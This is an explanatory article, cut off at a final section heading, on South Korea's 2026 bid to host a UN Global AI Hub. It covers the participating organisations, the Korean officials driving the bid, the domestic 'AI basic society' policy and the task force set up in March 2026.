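# South Korea's bid to host a UN AI Hub

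## What the UN AI Hub is and who is involved

The Global AI Hub, which South Korean officials first called the UN AI Hub, is a planned international centre in South Korea where United Nations bodies, development banks, the Korean government and companies would work together on uses of artificial intelligence (AI). It would address problems that a country can do little about alone, such as disease, hunger, climate change, displacement and job losses. Staff of the international organisations would be based there. *인천시, '글로벌 AI 허브' 유치 본격화…다음달 16일 AI 협의체 출범* (김, 2026), a report for the Korean news site iNews24, describes a campus where these staff would run joint projects, test AI systems in real settings and discuss policy and technical standards.

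As of early December 2026, the hub has not been built. Six UN bodies signed a letter of intent on 17 March 2026, and South Korea made a joint declaration with nine international organisations and five development banks on 21 May. The government has not chosen a site. 김 reports that officials in Incheon, one of the competing cities, expect a call for bids in December, proposals in January 2027 and a decision around February. Neither the government nor any of the UN bodies appears to have announced a host agreement, the binding document an international body normally needs to set up in a country.

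Some accounts overstate the bid's progress. The ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, titled its page on the May event *Launch of the Global AI Hub* (2026). A few days later, The Asia Business Daily's *Fierce Competition for the AI Hub Amid Rival Bids* (2026) presented the bid as already won. But the same article reports that the government was still choosing a host city, negotiating how many staff the organisations would send and what share of the staff would be Korean, and hoping to open the hub in 2027. By then, South Korea had secured only the organisations' willingness to plan a hub with it.

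### What kind of thing it is, and what to call it

Officials have described the project in several ways. On 10 March 2026, the prime minister's office spoke of creating a platform to coordinate AI matters across UN agencies and hosting its headquarters, according to MLex's *South Korea to initiate, host platform to coordinate AI issues* (2026). A week later, the government described it as a platform on which UN bodies and Korea's public and private sectors would develop AI-based solutions to global problems, as Gokce (2026) reported for the Turkish news agency Anadolu in *South Korea signs letter of intent with 6 UN agencies*. In a telephone call with the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, on 18 March, Prime Minister Kim Min-seok called it an international programme to advance discussion of technology, rules and education, according to Diplomacy Beyond's *South Korea Signs Letter of Intent with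 Six UN Agencies* (2026).

To coordinate the UN's work on AI, a body in Korea would need some authority over that work, or at least the agreement of every agency concerned, while a campus would need only tenants. The plan has drifted towards a campus, which is easier to bring about, though policy and standards are still among its intended functions. In March, Breeze in Busan's *South Korea's UN AI Push Enters a New Phase* (2026), a commentary from one of the cities with an interest in the outcome, allowed for something smaller still: a training platform, a centre for cooperation on particular themes, or functions spread over several sites.

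The name changed within the same few weeks, from "UN AI Hub", the working title in early March, to "Global AI Hub". Diplomacy Beyond uses both names in its account of the signing on 17 March, with the new one for the project the signatories agreed to work on. The Asia Business Daily uses the new name in its caption to a photograph of a government committee meeting on 24 March. Officials do not seem to have given a reason in public. One plausible guess is that the old name overstated the hub's status, since the UN General Assembly had not created the hub and has restricted others' use of the UN's name since 1946. The wish to bring in development banks may also have played a part, although the banks joined only in May. The Asia Business Daily's *Goyang City to Pursue Hosting of UN Global AI Hub* shows the city of Goyang still using a mixture of the two names in August.

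Several other "hubs" are easy to confuse with this one. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) leads an AI Hub for Sustainable Development in Rome with the Italian government. A Korean provincial governor has visited it, according to UNDP's *South Korea Governor of Chungcheongnam-do Province visits the AI Hub*. The ITU runs a web portal called the UN AI Resource Hub. The World Bank opened an AI and Digital Knowledge Center in Songdo, a district of Incheon, in December 2025. Digital Today's *South Korea declares Global AI Hub vision with nine international organisations* reports that the Korean finance minister wants to link the development banks' work in Korea with the Global AI Hub, but the two are separate.

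### Nine organisations of different kinds

"UN agency" is a loose term for the nine organisations in the May declaration. They differ in legal type, which determines who can make commitments on their behalf.

A specialised agency has its own founding treaty, member states and budget, and an agreement ties it to the UN. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the World Health Organization (WHO) are specialised agencies, and the first two are older than the UN. Funds and programmes are parts of the UN that the General Assembly set up for particular kinds of work, and they rely largely on voluntary contributions. They include UNDP, the children's fund UNICEF, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the World Food Programme (WFP). The UN runs WFP jointly with the Food and Agriculture Organization, a specialised agency. The refugee agency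 UNHCR is formally the office of a High Commissioner under the General Assembly, but it works much like the programmes. The International Organization for Migration (IOM) is a "related organisation". It has its own constitution and members, like a specialised agency, but it joined the UN system only in 2016 and on looser terms.

| Organisation | Legal type | Main governing body | Headquarters | Joined the hub plan |
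|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | Specialised agency | Conference and governing body of governments, employers and workers | Geneva | March 2026 |
| ITU | Specialised agency | Conference and council of its member states | Geneva | March 2026 |
| WHO | Specialised agency | World Health Assembly | Geneva | March 2026 |
| UNDP | Fund or programme | Executive board of states | New York | March 2026 |
| WFP | Joint programme of the UN and the Food and Agriculture Organization | Executive board of states | Rome | March 2026 |
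| UNICEF | Fund or programme | Executive board of states | New York | May 2026 |
| UNEP | Fund or programme | UN Environment Assembly | Nairobi | May 2026 |
| UNHCR | Office under the General Assembly | General Assembly, with an executive committee of states | Geneva | May 2026 |
| IOM | Related organisation | Council of its member states | Geneva | March 2026 |

No single person or assembly in the UN could approve the hub. The Secretary-General has a large say in who heads UNDP, UNICEF or UNEP, but cannot instruct the ILO, the ITU, the WHO or the IOM, whose own members elect their chiefs. He can only bring them together for talks. The head of an organisation can probably post a few people to Korea on his or her own authority, but would normally need the governing body's approval for a permanent office with a line in the budget. South Korea is one state among many on these bodies, and at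 the ILO employers and trade unions vote as well. The government's negotiations "with the UN", as Korean reports describe them, may turn out to be nine separate negotiations. Some could succeed while others stall, and the hub could open with only some of the organisations now listed.

The five banks also have their own boards. They are the World Bank, the Asian Development Bank, the Inter-American Development Bank, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development and the Central American Bank for Economic Integration. All are multilateral development banks, which means that many states own them and they finance development. The World Bank is legally a UN specialised agency, but its shareholders run it quite independently of the UN. The other four are outside the UN system.

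Countries usually commit to hosting an international body in steps. A letter of intent is a signed statement that the parties are willing to work towards an agreement, and it does not bind them. A joint declaration publicly states shared aims, often with more participants, and ordinarily creates no legal duties either. A host agreement between the state and the international body is legally binding. It sets out the body's legal status in the country, its premises, the host's support, and its privileges and immunities, such as exemption from local courts and taxes. Soon after the March signing, Breeze in Busan pointed out that the letter of intent settled none of these terms. South Korea has signed host agreements before, for example with the Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in developing countries and has its headquarters in Songdo.

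### What the UN already does on AI

The UN already had many AI programmes and bodies before South Korea made its offer, many of them in Geneva. The oldest is AI for Good, which the ITU leads with dozens of other UN bodies. It started with a summit in 2017 and now runs talks, start-up competitions and training year-round. Its subjects overlap heavily with those of the planned hub. Scarabino (2026), in *AI for Good Member States Briefing*, lists discussion series on AI and work, humanitarian action and biodiversity, and a competition that has picked more than 200 start-ups from over 1,000 applicants to pitch AI products for global problems. The ITU's web portal lists more than 785 AI activities by 55 UN entities. A campus in Korea would therefore have to offer something that these bodies cannot already get from one another, such as computing power, engineers or test sites.

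UN bodies also compare and coordinate their AI work in an inter-agency working group, which the ITU leads with UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. UNESCO drew up the UN system's main text on the ethics of AI, but it is not among the nine organisations in the Korean plan. Its absence is a noticeable gap in a project that began as a platform to coordinate AI across the UN.

The General Assembly created two newer bodies by resolution in August 2025. The first, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts who assess the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI and write an annual report. Kim Ju-ho, a computer scientist at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, is a member, according to The Korea Times' *Korean professor selected as member of new UN AI panel* (2026). The panel presents its report to the second body, the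 Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a recurring meeting where governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss how countries should cooperate on AI.

On 16 October 2026, the president of the General Assembly appointed Cha Ji-hoon, South Korea's ambassador to the UN, and Mutryce Agatha Williams, the ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis, to lead preparations for the Dialogue's 2027 meeting, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026). (Cha Ji-hoon is not Cha Ji-ho, a member of parliament who has been one of the hub's main promoters.) The meeting will take place on 3 and 4 May 2027. EconoTimes' *South Korean Envoy Named Co-Chair of 2027 U.N. AI Governance Dialogue* (2026) gives the location as New York. The post gives South Korean diplomats standing and a reason to talk to every delegation about AI in the months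 when the government hopes to settle the hub's terms. It gives them no formal influence over the hub, because the Dialogue has no power over the agencies and banks on which the hub depends.

Much of the wider UN debate about AI is about controlling it. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, has repeatedly called for international governance of AI's risks, which governments would have to negotiate. The hub is mostly about using AI in clinics, food aid and public services. Breeze in Busan saw an opening for South Korea in this division, because Geneva would keep the diplomacy while the locations for training and applied work were still undecided. That reading fits the campus described later better than the coordinating headquarters described on 10 March.

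### Who acts for South Korea

The president heads South Korea's government, and the prime minister coordinates the ministries. President Lee Jae-myung has backed the hub but left most of the negotiating to others. In May he met the head of the International Labour Organization (ILO) in Seoul and welcomed the ILO's part in the project, according to The Korea Herald's *Lee, ILO chief discuss S. Korea's global AI hub initiative*. Lee's office supplied much of the strategy. The Asia Business Daily names two officials from the office: Kim Woo-chang, the secretary for AI policy, and Oh Hyun-joo, a deputy director of the National Security Office who has experience negotiating with international organisations.

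Kim Min-seok, as prime minister, was the public face of the bid in its first months. He convened the task force that brought the ministries together, travelled to New York and Geneva, and hosted the May ceremony. *AI-focused PM nominee faces confirmation test* (Bahk, 2026) reported that in June the president nominated Han Seong-sook, a former chief executive of the Korean internet company Naver, to succeed him. She was in office by 3 October, according to The Korea Herald's *PM Han underscores power of culture on National Foundation Day* (2026). Han knows the technology industry far better than Kim did, but the agency chiefs had made their first promises to Kim.

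The Ministry of Science and ICT handles the day-to-day work. AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026) still names Bae Kyung-hoon as its minister in December. One of its vice ministers, Ryu Je-myung, signed the letter of intent for South Korea. The ministry also runs the site selection with the National Information Society Agency, a public body for digital policy, according to the Electronic Times article *'글로벌 AI 허브' 입지 선정 시동…전국 지자체 유치 경쟁 본격화* (박, 2026).

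The foreign ministry used its network to arrange the meetings with the international organisations, while the finance ministry deals with the development banks. In July both ministries joined the science ministry in explaining the hub to diplomats from some 60 countries, 이 (2026) reported for the news agency Newspim in *정부, 주한 외교단에 '글로벌 AI 허브' 합동 브리핑…60여개국 참석*. Briefing them made sense because the same countries sit on the governing bodies of the nine organisations. The government's pitch to foreign countries borrows from its domestic "AI basic society" programme, which aims to give everyone access to AI and a share in its benefits. In October the finance minister promised to help build a global version that leaves no country behind, according to The Korea Herald's *Finance minister pledges support for global 'AI basic society'* (2026).

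## From a party plan to a government project, 2024 to February 2026

### A plan drafted in opposition

The Asia Business Daily gives the fullest account of the hub's origins. It reports that in 2024 Lee Jae-myung, then leader of the Democratic Party, asked Cha Ji-ho, one of the party's new members of parliament, to develop an AI strategy. In November the party set up a Future Governance Committee, where Cha worked with Kim Woo-chang, a professor at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST). They drafted a plan for an alliance of UN agencies.

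Cha had worked with Doctors Without Borders and taught at the University of Manchester, and he knew senior UN officials from those years. He represents Osan, south of Seoul. *글로벌 이어 '아태 AI 허브'까지…韓, 세계 AI 거점 속도낸다* (박, 2026) lists Osan among the places that want to host the hub. Kim is now Lee's secretary for AI policy.

Within weeks of the committee's creation, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and parliament impeached him. Cha reportedly attended rallies for Yoon's removal during the day and worked on the AI strategy at night. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, and Lee won the election that followed in June.

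This account comes from officials involved in the project, who worked in the presidential office, the government, the Democratic Party and Cha's office. They spoke days after the joint declaration of May 2026, when they had good reason to trace the success back to the president. The article also wrongly calls Lee the leader of the ruling party in 2024. The Democratic Party had a majority in parliament, but it was in opposition until June 2025. Yoon ran the government's AI policy, and in September 2024 he launched a presidential committee to make South Korea one of the top three countries in AI, according to the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024). Lee later adopted the same goal.

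Even by the insiders' account, the 2024 plan was for UN agencies to work together on AI. The proposal to bring that work to South Korea came roughly a year later, after a regional summit in Gyeongju.

### Where "AI basic society" comes from

The Lee government calls the social side of its AI policy the "AI basic society". The phrase adds AI to an idea Lee had promoted for years. As mayor of Seongnam and then governor of Gyeonggi Province, he gave 24-year-olds regular payments to spend in local shops. In the 2022 presidential campaign, which he narrowly lost, he promised every citizen a basic income that would reach 1 million won a year. Paying that to about 51 million people would have cost roughly 50 trillion won a year, around a twelfth of the state budget at the time. Later in 2022 he began to speak more broadly of a "basic society", in which the community guarantees the essentials of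 life. The term left open how much would come in cash and how much in services such as housing, care and medicine.

The head of the Korea Institute for Health and Social Affairs, a state research body, interprets the government's "basic society" policy as using the minimum as a floor from which people can reach a better life. He was addressing the possible reading of "basic" as a bare minimum when he opened a November 2025 conference on decentralization and the basic society (*지방분권과 기본사회 학술대회*, 2025).

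Lee first cited AI as a reason for basic income. In May 2024 he called basic income "an inevitable system in the age of artificial intelligence", according to Kim Seung-jung's *The evolution of the universal basic income*. The usual reasoning is that most people get their share of what an economy produces through wages, and will need another way to get it if machines do much of the work.

By March 2025 he had also told AI experts that AI would make it possible to fund a basic society, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae-myung "If a company like Nvidia emerges*. He imagined a Korean company like Nvidia, the American maker of AI chips, with the public owning 30 per cent of the shares. Citizens would then gain from AI both as part-owners and through taxes on the companies that profit from it.

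Cha puts more weight on access to the technology. In *AI transformation requires redesigning the future social architecture* (2026), from a conference in Shanghai, he describes AI as "public intelligence", infrastructure that can operate across borders. He would use it first to strengthen health care, education, lending to people whom banks overlook, and the early detection of households in trouble. He sees the hub as an extension of this, with shared tools and infrastructure that could help developing countries make up for decades of too little investment in people's skills.

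### The programmes behind the phrase

The best-known programme is "AI for everyone". In its 2025 election platform, the Democratic Party (더불어민주당, 2025) listed it under economic and industrial policy, alongside 50,000 advanced AI chips and a promise of 100 trillion won in private investment. After the election, the committee that planned the new government's agenda set up a task force on the subject, which met 12 times in its first two weeks, according to Financial News' *Gukjeongwi Begins to Materialize AI National Agenda Planning and Policy Vision* (2025).

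By July 2026 the project had become a plan to offer people free AI. 최 (2026) reported for the Electronic Times that the government also intends to open public data to companies and to use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a person, in public services. AsiaOne reported that a public AI service, apparently this one, is due to start on 15 December 2026.

The government's AI action plan, the National AI Strategy Committee's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (February 2026), covers the welfare side. South Koreans generally have to apply for the benefits they are entitled to, so people who do not know about a benefit miss out. The plan calls for a welfare system that uses AI to move away from this rule, and it lists several social security laws that parliament would have to amend. It also promises better emergency care and remote medicine, and jobs in which people work alongside AI. These measures are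 a small part of the plan. Of its 326 recommendations to ministries, the science ministry is responsible for 121 and the welfare ministry for 17.

Cha has tried to turn the idea into legal rights. On 2 September 2026 he and 11 other lawmakers introduced a bill on the AI basic society, according to ZDNet Korea's *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의* (2026). The bill would give everyone a right to basic AI services and let people demand an explanation of a decision made by AI, object to it, have it reviewed and seek a remedy for harm. A new subcommittee would investigate violations and order corrections. The government would have to write a national plan every three years, and provinces and large cities would write their own.

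Basic income is moving separately and more slowly. In April 2026 the government was using a task force and commissioned research to prepare a pilot for 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government Launches Institutionalization of Lee Jae-myung's 'Basic Income'*. The pilot would focus on young and middle-aged adults whom existing support misses. The model under study is a "participation income", which people receive in return for some contribution to society. This is much narrower than the universal payment Lee promised in 2022.

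### Objections and the government's replies

The oldest objection to basic income is its cost. Kim Seung-jung notes that many people regard it as an ideal that no government could carry out. Lee replies that AI will generate the money, and by 2026 ministers could point to some. That June, Prime Minister Kim Min-seok told a World Economic Forum meeting in China that Korean chip companies were making enormous profits. He was considering linking the new wealth from AI to basic income, according to Chosun's *Korean Prime Minister Kim Proposes Linking AI Wealth to Basic Income*. However, a basic income is a permanent commitment, and chip profits rise and fall sharply. The limited pilot is probably a better guide to what the government thinks it can afford.

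Critics also find the idea vague. The legal study *기본사회의 규범론적 재구성에 관한 시론(試論)* finds that discussion of the basic society in South Korea has mostly stayed at the level of political slogans or additions to individual welfare schemes. It proposes treating the basic society as a modern reading of duties that the constitution already places on the state. Cha's bill partly answers the complaint, since the right to have a decision reviewed is concrete, but the bill covers only services within South Korea. The "global AI basic society" remains much vaguer, as the finance minister's promise to leave no country behind is an aim almost any government could endorse.

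A free service backed by the state could also take customers from private AI companies. Kim Yong-beom, the president's chief of policy, set out the government's position in a July 2026 Facebook post, covered in 최's article *靑 김용범 “모두의 AI로 인공지능 주권 확보…시장 돌면 정부는 퇴장”*. He argued that if the government leaves AI entirely to the market, nobody will move first. He said the state should therefore take on the early risk, help companies with obstacles they cannot overcome alone, and then withdraw. Companies would still make and sell the AI. He also argued on security grounds that a country that runs on foreign AI is helpless if the supplier cuts it off, raises prices or changes policy.

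장's *이재명 정부의 인공지능(AI) 진흥 정책*, a policy paper from Germany's Friedrich Ebert Foundation, reports that private investment in AI in South Korea was about 1.3 billion dollars, roughly an eightieth of the American figure. This supports Kim's claim that the market has been slow to act. The paper also reports that 51.8 per cent of Korean workers had used generative AI for their jobs, against 26.5 per cent in the United States. Many Koreans evidently started using AI without a state service, so dependence on foreign suppliers is a stronger argument for one than lack of access. Kim's promise to withdraw may be hard to keep, because people used to a free service will resist losing it.

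The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights* asks whether a policy centred on speed and competitiveness reflects the views of citizens and workers. The government did present the action plan to 330 organisations in December 2025 and invite public comments, but only after officials had written a draft. In June 2026 the National AI Strategy Committee and the government's Basic Society Committee held a joint workshop on reducing social gaps in the age of AI, according to 김 (2026), in *"AI 혜택 모두 누려야"…정부, 'AI 기본사회' 논의 자리 마련*.

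### Taking the idea to the UN, September 2025

The international version dates back almost to the start of the Lee government's AI strategy. At its first meeting, on 8 September 2025, the National AI Strategy Committee made contributing to a "global AI basic society" one of the three main parts of its programme, alongside building up the AI industry and spreading AI through the economy and government.

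South Korea was serving a two-year term on the UN Security Council and held its monthly presidency in September 2025, when leaders gathered for the General Assembly's annual meeting. This gave Lee an unusually good platform. In his General Assembly speech on 23 September, *Address by His Excellency Lee Jae Myung* (2025), he called for "AI for all" to become the "new normal" for the international community, but he did not use the phrase "AI basic society". He warned that countries that passively accepted the changes AI brings would face deeper inequality and human rights abuses.

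Lee used the phrase the next day in the Security Council. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had made a debate on AI and international security the main event of the country's council presidency, and Lee became the first Korean president to chair a council meeting. He warned of a "silicon curtain" between countries with advanced AI and those without, according to the text in Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Jaemyung's Opening Remarks at the UN Security Council Open Debate*. He said South Korea was working to make "the basic AI society" and "AI for all" the norm of the era. Abroad, "basic AI society" lost its connection with basic income and public shareholdings and came to mean that poorer countries should share in the technology. This message was safer for diplomats and much closer to the work of development agencies. Lee did not offer to host the UN's AI work in either speech.

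Lee also pointed to the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, although it had taken place under Yoon. South Korea and Britain organised it as a follow-up to the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. Ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration, which added innovation and inclusion to Bletchley's focus on safety. Sixteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and China's Zhipu AI, voluntarily committed to publish how they would handle severe risks from their most advanced models. The summit showed that South Korea could bring rival governments and companies together on AI. It had little to do with running a permanent institution, and its emphasis on inclusion was more useful to the later bid than the safety commitments were.

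### Gyeongju and the Asia-Pacific AI Centre

At both UN meetings, Lee announced that South Korea would seek agreement on an AI initiative at the next summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC). APEC is a forum of 21 economies, including the United States, China and Japan. It works by consensus, and its declarations do not bind its members. South Korea chaired APEC in 2025, and the leaders met in Gyeongju on 31 October and 1 November.

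Lee told the other leaders on the second day that South Korea would create a "Global AI Basic Society" whose benefits all humanity could share equally. He also spoke of an Asia-Pacific AI Centre that his government was working to establish, according to *President Lee* (Seong, 2025). The centre would help governments exchange AI policies and narrow the gaps between their capabilities. These are modest tasks, and Lee's wording suggests a Korean institution serving the region rather than a new APEC body.

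The Asia Business Daily reports that the leaders' joint declaration provided for the centre to be in South Korea. An APEC official told the newspaper that some countries had opposed this and that Oh Hyun-joo, of the National Security Office, had negotiated through the night to save the provision. Under a consensus rule, a single determined opponent could have kept it out.

The centre is easy to confuse with the Asia-Pacific AI hub zones, which are districts within South Korea where companies would develop and test AI under lighter regulation. The government chose their sites in September 2026. 박 traces the zones to the APEC summit and treats them as separate from the Global AI Hub. But the ambition behind them predates the summit. In slides from September 2025, Taewon Kim, a director at the National Information Society Agency, showed an "AI Hub of Asia-Pacific" as part of the national strategy.

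The Asia Business Daily presents the Gyeongju summit as the direct trigger for the bid. Afterwards, people in the presidential office began to think that if South Korea could attract APEC's AI work, it could attract other organisations' AI work too. Kim Woo-chang proposed gathering the AI functions of all international organisations in the country. His proposal added a location to the 2024 plan for an alliance of UN agencies, and led to the prime minister's task force in March 2026.

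The APEC result was weaker evidence for this than it may have seemed. South Korea hosted and chaired the Gyeongju summit and had strong influence over the text, and the other members only had to accept a non-binding provision. For the hub, UN agencies would have to move staff and find money for them, and South Korea does not chair their governing bodies. Still, the summit gave officials a recent example of foreign governments agreeing to put an AI institution in the country. It also gave Oh, who later advised on the hub, practice in negotiating for such an institution.

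### The position in February 2026

South Korea's parliament also passed a general law on AI, the AI Basic Act, on 26 December 2024, less than two weeks after it impeached Yoon. The law took effect in January 2026. According to the OECD's online catalogue of national AI policies, it merged 19 bills and gave a legal basis to a national AI plan, a national committee and an AI safety institute. It combines support for the industry with duties of transparency, safety and accountability for high-risk and generative AI. 양 (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, calls it the second law of its kind in the world and places it between the European model, which stresses fundamental rights, and the American one, which stresses industry, but closer to the American. The Act helped the bid by showing that South Korea had AI rules in force while most countries were still discussing them. It gave less support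 to the claim that South Korea puts people's rights first, and Cha's bill is meant to fill that gap.

The summary of the February action plan, which also serves as the national AI plan for 2026 to 2028, mentions the UN as one of several forums in which South Korea would promote its views on AI technology and rules. The only international hub it lists is the special zone for the Asia-Pacific region. The prime minister's office announced Kim Woo-chang's larger proposal a few weeks later. The proposal may already have been circulating in the presidential office, but it was not among the plan's headline goals.

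## The task force and the hosting committee, March 2026

Prime Minister Kim Min-seok convened the first meeting of a government-wide task force for the hub on 10 March 2026. According to MLex, his office assigned the task force to support South Korea in discussions about creating an AI platform within the UN and to try to bring the platform's headquarters to South Korea. The office hoped the platform would let UN agencies share AI infrastructure and run joint projects on global problems.

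In March 2026 South Korea was both proposing a UN AI platform and bidding to host it. The UN had no such platform, so the task force needed people who could design one as well as diplomats who could argue for the location. Countries usually bid for something that already exists, as South Korea did when Busan sought the 2030 World Expo and lost to Riyadh in a vote by member states of the body that oversees expos.

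Kim also described the bid as part of South Korea's push to become one of the world's top three AI powers, according to Diplomacy Beyond. The National AI Strategy Committee's February action plan instead placed international work under its third pillar, contributing to a global AI basic society. That pillar covers two of the plan's 12 fields: the AI basic society at home and "global AI initiatives" abroad.

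The two purposes are partly compatible. In May, Cha Ji-ho, a member of parliament who helped draft the original plan, told The Asia Business Daily that designing global standards with UN agencies would create opportunities for Korean AI companies. But the purposes would conflict if, say, a health agency at the hub preferred a cheaper foreign system to a Korean one. The government would then have to decide whether to put the agency or the Korean company first.

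### The committee meeting of 24 March

Two weeks after the task force first met, a higher-level hosting committee met at the government complex in central Seoul. Between the two meetings, Kim toured the United States and Switzerland, and six UN bodies signed the letter of intent. Kim had said he would chair a new committee for the bid.

The Asia Business Daily calls the hosting committee the "Global AI Hub Attraction Committee". South Korean governments have often formed such committees to compete for international events, and an earlier prime minister co-chaired the one for Busan's expo bid. Typically, working officials prepare the proposals, and a committee of senior figures approves them and settles disputes between ministries. The hub's task force and hosting committee appear to follow this pattern.

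Kim Woo-chang, the president's secretary for AI policy, reported to the committee on progress and future plans. He was an obvious choice because he had first proposed bringing the international organisations' AI work to South Korea. His report also meant that the committee heard from the presidential office rather than the ministry that had signed the letter a week earlier. By then the government had to move from winning support to settling the terms the letter had left open.

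### Why the prime minister led the bid

South Korea already had several bodies for coordinating AI policy. The president chairs the National AI Strategy Committee. Its action plan describes a council of chief AI officers, made up of vice ministers from the ministries and chaired by the president's senior secretary for AI. A third body first met in November 2025, when about 20 ministers and senior officials discussed science and technology and endorsed ten mostly AI-related items, according to MLex's *South Korean ministers hold inaugural AI meeting* (2025).

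| Body | Chair | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Strategy Committee | The president | Long-term strategy and the national action plan |
| Council of chief AI officers | The president's senior secretary for AI | Coordination between ministries at vice-minister level |
| Science and technology ministers' meeting | The prime minister at first, then the science minister | Review of ministries' plans |
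| Hub task force | Convened by the prime minister | Preparation of the bid |
| Hosting committee | The prime minister | Oversight of the bid |

The three older bodies dealt mainly with domestic policy, but the hub also needed a diplomatic campaign. The science ministry understood AI and computing but could not give orders to the foreign ministry, which had the contacts, or to the Ministry of Planning and Budget, which controlled the money. Under South Korea's constitution, the prime minister directs the ministries on the president's behalf. A prime minister also has the rank to meet the heads of international organisations and can usually spend more time on a single project than a president can.

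Kim chaired the first session of the ministers' meeting in November 2025, and MLex reported that the science minister would probably chair later ones. This suggests that the government expected the prime minister to show that such work was a priority, and the ministry to then take over the routine parts. Similarly, Kim led the hub campaign in public from March to May, and by the end of June the science ministry was leading the search for a site.

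### How the work was divided

The Asia Business Daily's insider account describes a small group working quickly. Kim Woo-chang and Cha coordinated the task force. The prime minister, Cha or the foreign ministry would hold talks with the international organisations late at night, presumably because of the time difference with Geneva and New York, and Kim Woo-chang would then revise the strategy with the presidential office at dawn. The negotiators could therefore change their offer from one day to the next without waiting for every ministry to comment.

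The letter of intent came only a week after the task force's first meeting. That was hardly enough time for six organisations to consider a new proposal, clear a text with their lawyers and agree to sign it, so much of the persuasion must have happened earlier, through Cha's contacts and the foreign ministry. The task force probably formalised a campaign that was already well under way and brought in the ministries that would have to fund and run the hub.

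Cha had an unusual role for a member of parliament. Governing parties in South Korea regularly coordinate policy with the government and the presidential office, but Cha also met senior UN officials himself to win their support. He could not commit the state, and a vice minister of science signed the letter. In April the president gave Cha a plaque of appreciation for his work on AI basic society policy. The plaque was dated 10 April, less than four weeks after the signing.

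This arrangement suited the early stage of the bid, when the aim was to interest agency chiefs. It is less suited to negotiating immunities, staff numbers and budgets, where an agency needs to know which Korean official can make a binding promise. It also relied heavily on a few people staying in their posts. Cha's term in parliament runs until 2028, but the government jobs were less secure.

The government had also created a new unit for the hub by 30 June, according to 박's article on the search for a site. Task forces usually borrow staff from ministries, which eventually want them back. A dedicated unit gives the project a better chance of keeping its files and experience when the political leadership changes, as it did on 1 July with a change of prime minister.

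### From Kim Min-seok to Han Seong-sook

Kim was still in office on 24 June, when he spoke at the World Economic Forum meeting in China. He said he would like South Korea to reach the top tier, or even first place, in physical AI, meaning AI that controls robots and other machines, according to Financial News' *Prime Minister Kim Says He Is Considering Linking AI-Generated Wealth* (2026). The president had already nominated Han Seong-sook to replace him. Han was then the minister for small businesses and start-ups, as 장 (2026) noted in *AI 수석에 AWS 이기혁 내정…李정부 'AI G3' 새 판 짠다*. She took office as prime minister on 1 July and presumably also became chair of the hosting committee.

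Kim had personal reasons to want a visible success. He had run for mayor of Seoul in 2002, and Korean commentators had long seen him as a possible leader of the Democratic Party, which was due to choose a leader in August 2026. The bid gave him meetings with the heads of UN agencies and a large ceremony in Seoul in May. His ambition may help explain the publicity and haste, but it does not explain the project itself, because Cha and Kim Woo-chang had begun the plan before Kim Min-seok became prime minister, and the ministries continued it after he left.

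Han has given AI at least as much attention as Kim did, but she has talked mostly about the economy. iNews24 reported that at her confirmation hearing on 25 June she promised to use AI to change the structure of the economy and to protect vulnerable people. Her first official engagement as prime minister was a meeting with the ministers responsible for AI. Newspim reported that she pressed them to move faster and hoped AI would help the regions and help small companies grow alongside large ones. Seoul Shinmun added that she wanted bold investment in AI and advanced industries, and looser regulation.

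Her main programme is the government's "three megaprojects". They cover semiconductors, physical AI and AI data centres, and the use of AI in public administration, according to The Korea Herald's *PM calls for shared prosperity with Africa in era of AI transformation* (2026). On 27 August she told Democratic Party lawmakers that South Korea should become a country the world's AI industry cannot do without. She said the projects needed laws on matters such as electricity, water and industrial sites, according to iNews24's report on the party workshop.

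In September she told African ministers in Seoul that South Korea would share its experience of these projects. This comes close to the hub's purpose, since many of the agencies' largest programmes are in Africa, but South Korea can do it directly, without a UN campus. If the megaprojects and the hub compete for engineers, computing power or money, the megaprojects seem likely to come first. Kim had industrial ambitions too, so this is more a difference of emphasis than a break with his policy.

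Work on the hub has continued under Han. 이 reported that the ministries held a joint briefing for foreign diplomats, which came about two weeks after she took office. According to 김, Incheon was still preparing its bid in late November. The ministries have become more prominent in the project, and the prime minister less so.

### The gaps in the presidential office

The presidential office has become more important to AI policy in general. Han told the lawmakers in August that the office would be at the centre of the government's main AI tasks. Under Kim, the president's AI secretary had worked on the hub through a task force led by the prime minister. If Han's remark applies to the hub, the presidential office may now direct the work as well as supply the strategy.

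For part of the summer, however, that office had no senior secretary for AI, the post directly above Kim Woo-chang's, and the National AI Strategy Committee had no full-time vice chair. On 6 August, 박 (2026) reported in *韓 AI 리더십 공백… G3 동력 꺼져간다* that people in industry and universities were concerned that the long vacancies were weakening South Korea's attempt to become a top-three AI power. The criticism was about AI policy as a whole, and 박 acknowledged that the government had still begun work on a national AI computing centre and its "AI for everyone" programme. Work on the hub also continued, as the July briefing for diplomats took place before the government filled the posts.

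장 (2026) reported in *"李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대* that by 30 August the government had filled both jobs, which were vacant because key officials had left to take part in elections. Lee Hae-min became senior secretary for AI, and Ha Jung-woo, who had held that post earlier, became vice chair of the strategy committee. 장 describes AI policy as split three ways: the presidential office coordinates the ministries, the committee plans for the longer term, and the science ministry carries out the policy.

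The prime minister is not one of the three. She still has the same formal authority over the ministries and can settle disputes between them, such as one between the budget and science ministries over what the hub should cost. But an agency chief who dealt with Kim Min-seok in March would now probably have to deal mainly with the science ministry and the presidential office.

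## The prime minister's talks in New York and Geneva and the letter of intent, March 2026

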